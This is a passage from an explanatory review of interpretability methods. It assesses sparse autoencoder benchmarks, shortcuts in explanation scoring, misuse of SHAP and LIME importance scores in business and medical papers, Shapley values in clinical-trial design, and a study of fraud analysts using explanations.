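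The defence also works better for some purposes than for others. A researcher who wants to know which features the model uses can say that causal editing was only a proxy for that. The defence is weaker for an engineer who wants to edit facts, because the editing score is close to a direct measure of what she wants. If a soft-frozen SAE edits equally well, training the decoder without restriction has not helped her with this task.

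Some evidence against SAEs does not depend on trusting an interpretability score. Chanin cites a finding that two SAEs trained identically except for their random starting point share only about 30 percent of their features, so at most one of the two lists could be the correct list of the model's features. He also cites a comparison in which probes based on SAEs did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

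### Recovering features that the experimenter chose

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each vector was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. The researchers configured the SAEs with the true number of features and the average number active, then checked how closely each true feature matched its nearest decoder direction.

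The comparison covered four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for each vector. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of vectors, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns several nested dictionaries.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some common and many rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
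| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With many rare features, every SAE design explained about 71 percent of the variance, so explained variance could not be used to tell which SAE had recovered more of the features. With equally common features, the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67 percent. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8.

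A dictionary of wrong directions can reconstruct vectors well if it contains enough of them. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best one for a given vector has a cosine similarity of about one third and accounts for about a ninth of the vector's squared length. If each additional direction accounted for the same share of what remained, 20 directions would together account for about 90 percent. An SAE cannot search this thoroughly because its encoder makes only one pass, but the calculation suggests that 67 or 71 percent was not hard to reach here.

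The figure of 7 to 9 percent exaggerates the failure in one respect, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively common features. The rarest features occurred about three times per million vectors and the most common about 63,000 times. Under the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8 percent of features account for roughly 55 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent for almost 99 percent. TopK's result is therefore close to complete for describing typical activity, but not for a safety researcher looking for a rare but dangerous feature. The other three designs' failure can't be discounted in this way in the setting where all features were equally common.

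TopK's success shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. On a more realistic synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again scored highest, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true and learned features when 20 latents were active. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.44.

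Heap and colleagues had more success with a standard SAE on simpler artificial data. It recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was within the right range and the SAE had enough latents. The true features of real activations are unknown, so nobody can check whether the penalty is in the right range by comparing the result with them.

### Auditing the benchmark

Researchers mostly compare SAEs using a collection of tests called SAEBench. Chanin's audit, published in May 2026, starts from five properties that a good proxy should have. Its score should rise with true quality, where that is known, and as training proceeds. The score should stay nearly the same when the test is repeated on the same SAE, and it should differ between SAEs by more than its own noise. The resulting rankings should not depend on arbitrary settings.

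Two of the six metrics in the audit remove latents and measure the effect on a classifier. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognising one profession, such as nursing, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on data in which profession and gender coincide. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.

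| Metric | Variation between repeated runs | Correlation with true quality on synthetic data | During training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | 0.2–1.2% | 0.48 to 0.87 | rises |
| Interpretability | 0.5% | not testable | rises |
| Causal editing, main score | 0.2% | not testable | rises |
| SCR | 3–7% | 0.65 with 10 latents removed, −0.64 with 500 | falls in most settings |
| TPP | 3–39% | about 0 with 10 latents removed | falls with 50 or more removed |

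Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR. The fall in scores during training is weaker evidence for this advice than it looks, because it counts against the metric only if the SAE is improving. Training improves reconstruction and sparsity, but the synthetic experiments show that an SAE can do well on both and still have the wrong features. The strongest evidence comes from an artificial SAE that Chanin built from the true features of a synthetic model. It was perfect by construction, yet it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

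Of the metrics tested, sae-probes held up best. It is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the classifiers more carefully. Its score varied by only 0.2 percent between runs. On the original version with one latent, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, so the gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder and their trained SAE would be too small to interpret from single runs.

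Like the original, sae-probes doesn't test the decoder, so an SAE with shuffled decoder directions gets the same score. Probing scores can also be too close to the maximum to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. In the synthetic tests with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

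The benchmark is least reliable for comparing similar SAEs, which is the choice developers usually face. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which the synthetic experiments had shown to be poor evidence of correct features. On several other scores, a different variant scored best from each starting point. Regressional Goodhart therefore applies here too, and a developer who tries many variants and keeps the highest scorer will often be selecting a lucky run.

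### Interpretable latents and useful latents

People also use SAEs to steer models by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation vectors while the model generates text, for instance to make it talk about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer models better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Another language model judged whether the steered text contained the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

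The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among those with 520 or more active latents. A weak correlation is plausible because the interpretability score depends on the encoder, while steering uses the decoder.

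Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores roughly doubled, but only to between 0.29 and 0.40 on a scale that goes up to 2. The paper reports that the correlation with interpretability vanished after this selection. But the correlation it gives, −0.07, is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the steering score afterwards. An SAE that steered well to begin with could improve by a small percentage and still be among the best. The result therefore shows only that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE gains from selection.

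### Scoring a description without reading it

Another weakness of the interpretability score is the data used to compute it. In a common version called fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues also used, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents from GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. In most of the positive examples, the site had cut the passage so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token.

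A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on the negative examples were instead placed at random, the middle-token rule's expected accuracy would be 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, and this result does not depend on where the marks fall in the negative examples.

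The scoring models may not have used the shortcut, even though it was available. Chen found 16 examples per scorer in which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the scorers rarely followed it, but 16 examples are too few to settle the matter. Heap and colleagues' control provides some indirect evidence that scorers don't rely on such cues. They used a related set of tools in which Chen found similar cues. If the version they used contained the same cues, scorers that relied on them should have done well on the control too, but the scores were near chance.

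Chen also compared scores for 49 latents on the stored passages and on natural text cut at random positions. This test used a different task, in which the scorer, a commercial model called Jev, predicts how active the latent is at each token. Its predictions had an average correlation with the true activity of 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on the natural ones. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in other ways, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. The latents ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.73, so comparisons between latents may hold even if the absolute scores are too high.

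The shortcut would matter more if developers optimised for the score. Chen trained two small scorers on the stored passages, identical except that one was given no descriptions. On new latents, that one achieved 83 percent of the other's score. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description, cutting passages at random positions, and marking positive and negative examples in the same way. SAEBench's interpretability test shows passages without marks, so these particular rules cannot work on it.

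### Metrics based on human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed two metrics that separated trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. They studied image models, for which large collections of human labels exist. To compute MATCHScore, they look for a latent, or a combination of up to three, that is active on the same images to which people gave a label such as "striped belly". TAPAScore then tests whether the matching latents switch on or off as they should between two images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid belly and the same bird with a striped one.

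Both scores dropped clearly for untrained SAEs and random activations, and TAPAScore fell nearly to zero. Of three existing metrics, one hardly distinguished the conditions, another distinguished them on only one of two datasets, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. MATCHScore still needs a correction for the number of latents, because a larger random dictionary contains more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

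The two metrics can disagree. On the bird images, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents responded less reliably when the image changed. This suggests that some latents matched the "striped belly" label by responding to things that accompany a striped belly, such as other traits of the same species. The edited images are the stronger test, for the same reason that swapping the markers on an X-ray was more informative than a saliency map.

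An entirely untrained SAE is easier to outscore than the ones Korznikov and colleagues built, and Chanin's fully random SAE also scored below the trained one on all six language metrics. Klotz and colleagues did not test whether their scores would separate a trained SAE from one with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder. Applying the method to language models would require labelled texts and pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. It could then check for concepts that people had labelled, but not for unexpected features.

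## How researchers and users read importance scores

Wang and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME against known formulas because business researchers often train a model to predict something, such as which customers will leave, and then use importance scores to draw conclusions about the customers themselves. To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME.

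### Business papers

Of the papers, 97.8 percent ranked features by strength, and 75.4 percent interpreted the direction of a feature's influence. Neither is a mistake in itself. But Wang and colleagues judged that 42.5 percent of the papers interpreted the scores as describing the data rather than the model. An example of this would be writing "high prices make customers leave" instead of "high prices raise the predicted risk of leaving".

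Templates that leave the outcome blank illustrate how researchers describe importance scores. One reads, "Positive SHAP values indicate that the variable has a facilitative effect on" the outcome. In another, feature rankings "provide policymakers with evidence for strategies to improve" it. One published paper uses SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another recommends machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

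Human coders sorted the papers into those that clearly interpreted the scores as describing the data, those with ambiguous wording, and those that interpreted the scores as describing only the model. GPT-5.2 also reviewed every paper and had to supply supporting quotations. A paper counted as misuse only if it described a relationship with the real outcome, drew managerial recommendations from the scores, and nowhere limited its interpretation to the model. The printed rule also requires a severity rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 3, which is impossible. It is hard to judge how strict the rule was because of this condition, which may be left over from an earlier version of the scale. Where the human and machine labels disagreed, the researchers reread the paper and decided.

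The practice was much less common in leading business journals, where it appeared in nine of 56 papers (16.1 percent), compared with about 68 of the other 125 (54 percent). Stricter refereeing might explain the gap, but so might differences in authors or topics. The wider sample also wasn't random, because the search returned over a thousand papers and the researchers stopped screening once they had found 150 suitable ones.

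The review found that 42.5 percent of papers made claims that their method couldn't establish, but it didn't test how many of those claims are false. Nobody checked, for example, whether customers prefer those smartphone features. Many of the claims may well be correct, because SHAP's average agreement with the truth was high in the simulations by Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 was also instructed to count associative wording, such as "X is associated with higher Y", which is easier to get right than a causal claim.

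### Medical papers

In medicine, reviewers have mostly counted how often researchers check their explanations. Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, examined 70 studies that combined at least two kinds of molecular data, such as gene activity and DNA methylation. Of the 59 that predicted known subtypes, 22 used an attribution or importance method, most often SHAP. Only one explicitly tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust.

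Twenty-five of the 59 studies checked whether their findings were biologically plausible, for example by testing whether the highlighted genes belonged to known pathways, but only two examined their findings in an outside dataset.

Plausibility is weak evidence here because of where the labels come from. In 57 of the studies, the model predicted subtypes of the kind assigned by PAM50, a test based on the activity of a fixed set of genes. All 57 gave their models gene-activity data, and none reported leaving out the PAM50 genes or close stand-ins for them. Pilodiya and colleagues point out that such a model can partly reconstruct the test that produced its labels. A high importance score for a well-known breast cancer gene may therefore show only that the gene helps define the label.

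When several studies rank the same gene highly, their agreement doesn't mean much either. Sixty-two of the 70 studies used the same collection of patients, the Cancer Genome Atlas, so they don't independently confirm each other's results.

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) covers 371 studies of scans published between 2017 and 2024. Some validation of the explanations was reported in 193 studies and none in the other 178. Experts or users validated the explanations in 104 studies, 74 combined several approaches, eight compared the explanations with clinical knowledge, and ten used quantitative metrics (the categories overlap slightly). The count of ten is too high, because most of the metrics in those studies measured the quality of the model's predictions, not of its explanations.

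The experts mostly judged whether an explanation looked reasonable, not whether it was faithful to the model. Suppose a network recognises cancer from a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. A correct saliency map would highlight the label, and a radiologist would probably call it implausible. She would approve a map that highlighted the tumour, even though it misrepresented how the network worked. Her surprise at the first map is useful if it leads the developers to investigate the network, but harmful if they switch to an explanation method whose maps look more plausible to her.

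An older review, *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023), found even less checking. It covered 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied explanation methods to a practical problem and called the resulting model explainable. Of these, 152 did not evaluate the explanations in any way. Of the 35 that did, 16 were introducing their own method. Among the 138 papers that only applied existing methods, 19 (14 percent) evaluated the explanations. The two reviews covered different fields and defined evaluation differently, so the higher rate in cancer imaging doesn't show that practice has improved. All these counts may also miss checks that researchers ran but didn't report.

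### Caveats and recommendations

Some medical authors now state the limits of importance scores directly. Pilodiya and colleagues write that a ranked list of features describes the model, and that neither the list, nor a link to known pathways, nor replication elsewhere proves a causal mechanism on its own.

The caveat that importance scores are not causal matters for some advice more than others. A hospital can use a model's predictions to decide which patients to watch closely without assuming that the top-ranked features cause the disease. Advice to change one of those features, for instance by lowering a patient's blood pressure, needs causal evidence. A paper that says its SHAP values are not causal and then recommends treating the highest-scoring feature contradicts its own caveat.

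The count by Wang and colleagues would probably miss that paper. They instructed GPT-5.2 not to record misuse if authors explicitly said their explanations applied only to the model, regardless of what the authors then recommended. If such disclaimers became routine, the measured rate of misuse could fall even if the recommendations stayed the same.

### Eligibility rules said to have no effect

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial example in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean "no effect". The example is more complicated than it looks, and comes from a study of lung cancer trials by Liu and others, who built a tool called Trial Pathfinder to find out which eligibility rules a trial could drop.

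*Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, a later study of the blood cancer multiple myeloma, describes how the tool works. For any set of rules $S$, the tool selects the patients in a database of health records who satisfy them. It then compares those who received the treatment with those who received the alternative. The result is a hazard ratio $HR(S)$, the rate of death (or, in the myeloma study, of death or progression) under the treatment divided by the rate under the alternative. A value below 1 favours the treatment. The Shapley value of a rule is the average of

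$$HR(S\cup\{i\})-HR(S)$$

over all the orders in which the rules could be added.

The players in the game are rules and the payoff is the result of an imitated trial, so the scores don't explain a trained model's predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous features and say it could extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A rule has only two values, on and off, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

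Effects of opposite sign can still cancel, however, as they did for the guarantor in the loan model. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with no rules, 0.70 with only rule A, 0.70 with only rule B, and 0.80 with both. Then

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.70-0.80)+\tfrac12(0.80-0.70)=0$$

and rule B also scores zero. Yet dropping either rule from the full trial would change the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70.

The original study seems to have had a safeguard against this. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the rules doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the relative risk for overall survival by 0.05. The researchers got that figure by applying the reduced set of rules as a whole, so cancellation between individual rules can't distort it. On this account, the quoted sentence overstates what a Shapley value means, but the case for broader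 trials didn't depend on it alone.

Later uses of the tool have a more basic problem with the payoff. In *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, researchers imitated nine myeloma trials. When they applied the original eligibility rules as far as the records allowed, one database gave hazard ratios above 1 for five of the nine, meaning that the treatment looked worse than the alternative. The five real trials had found ratios between 0.39 and 0.79. The estimates were very uncertain, but for the CASTOR trial the real range (0.28 to 0.53) and the imitated range (0.69 to 1.71) didn't overlap. Readers can learn little about the real trial from a Shapley value calculated from such ratios, even if the arithmetic is exact.

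As precautions, the myeloma researchers recalculated the scores on 1,000 resampled datasets for each trial, considered dropping a rule only if it excluded at least 5 percent of patients, and combined the results from the trials and two databases by vote. The two databases sometimes gave different results for the same rule.

Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, applied a modified version to two trials of the drug dupilumab, one for asthma and one for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They too took values near zero to mean no significant effect. They kept only the rules with negative values and remeasured the treatment effect. The table shows the rate of flare-ups with the drug divided by the rate without it.

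| Disease | Real trial | Imitation with all available rules | Imitation with selected rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPD | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Asthma | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Makgoeng and colleagues state that the estimates changed by less than 10 percent from the original trials, but by their own figures, the changes were 55 percent for COPD and 20 percent for asthma. Even compared with the imitation that used all the available rules, the changes were 31 percent for COPD and just over 10 percent for asthma.

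Each change makes the drug look better, as expected, because a negative Shapley value means that a rule strengthens the apparent benefit, and keeping only those rules selects patients in whom the drug looks more effective. Part of the improvement may also be luck, as in regressional Goodhart, because the researchers chose the rules and measured the result on the same records. The selected rules admitted far more patients (118,739 instead of 4,333 for COPD), but a trial designer would want the effect confirmed on a second database before relying on them.

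### Shapley values in front of fraud analysts

The reviews barely cover whether importance scores help their users make decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed a total of 3,735 cases from five datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions.

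For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons based on those values. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The definition of the Shapley values varied at random while the layout stayed the same, and some cases had no explanation. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and participants' experience.

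The eight definitions differ in how they fill in hidden features. Two use a fixed value (zero or the mean), and one draws values evenly from a range. Two draw from the marginal distribution, either jointly or feature by feature, and one draws from the conditional distribution. Of the last two, one uses altered cases that would get a different prediction, and the other uses real cases with particular predictions.

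| How hidden features are filled in | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Evenly from a range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal, jointly | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, feature by feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
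| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered cases | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases with particular predictions | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The last three columns are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means an improvement over no explanation. For clarity, it means the explanation was clearer than the average explanation.

None of the definitions reliably changed accuracy, but the results don't rule out a useful effect. The standard errors imply a range of about 0.8 to 1.7 for the definition with the best result (1.19) and about 0.5 to 1.1 for the one with the worst (0.76).

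Confidence rose with every definition, most clearly with the conditional values, the altered cases and the mean. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a warning sign, but a more direct test would compare how often people follow the model when it is wrong, with and without an explanation.

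The standard metrics did not predict which explanations people found clear. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score but the least clear explanations, and the definition with the best insertion score gave the second least clear. In an analysis of individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated importance on a few features, which are supposed to be easier to follow, were associated with lower confidence.

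This is good evidence against using such metrics instead of asking users, but the metrics may still measure faithfulness, because a faithful account of a convoluted model could well be confusing. The metrics also could not have predicted which explanations improved decisions, since no explanation measurably did.

### Using imperfect scores to find errors

The pragmatic defence of importance scores is that they can be useful without being exact. A developer who looks at several imperfect scores and investigates anything odd may find errors that don't show up in accuracy figures. The best evidence comes from real shortcuts that scores helped to expose: the message headers in the newsgroup classifier, the source tags on horse photos, and the position markers on chest X-rays. In the last two cases, the scores only had to give researchers something worth testing, because the researchers then edited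 the images and confirmed that the model's output changed.

Wang and colleagues similarly recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. Comparing importance scores across equally accurate models can serve as a first check, but averaging them was less helpful. When they averaged the scores of ten good models, LIME's rankings improved, but SHAP's directions became less accurate than those from the single best model.

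The published successes don't show how often importance scores help developers find shortcuts, because researchers report the shortcuts they find and nobody can count the ones they miss. In the watermark experiments, the maps barely distinguished networks that relied on the watermark from those that did not, so a developer using them could miss real shortcuts and investigate false ones. A fair test would give two groups of developers the same models with planted faults, show importance scores to only one group, and count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. The fraud study doesn't answer this question because its participants were judging cases, not looking for faults in the model.

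The defence also relies on the follow-up check, which many of the medical papers did not report. In debugging, a developer can do this check in seconds by removing a tag from a photo or entering a lower debt. A data-level claim is harder to check. A company that wants to know whether a new phone feature would win customers needs an experiment, or at least a method designed for causal questions, and the importance score can only help it decide what to test.
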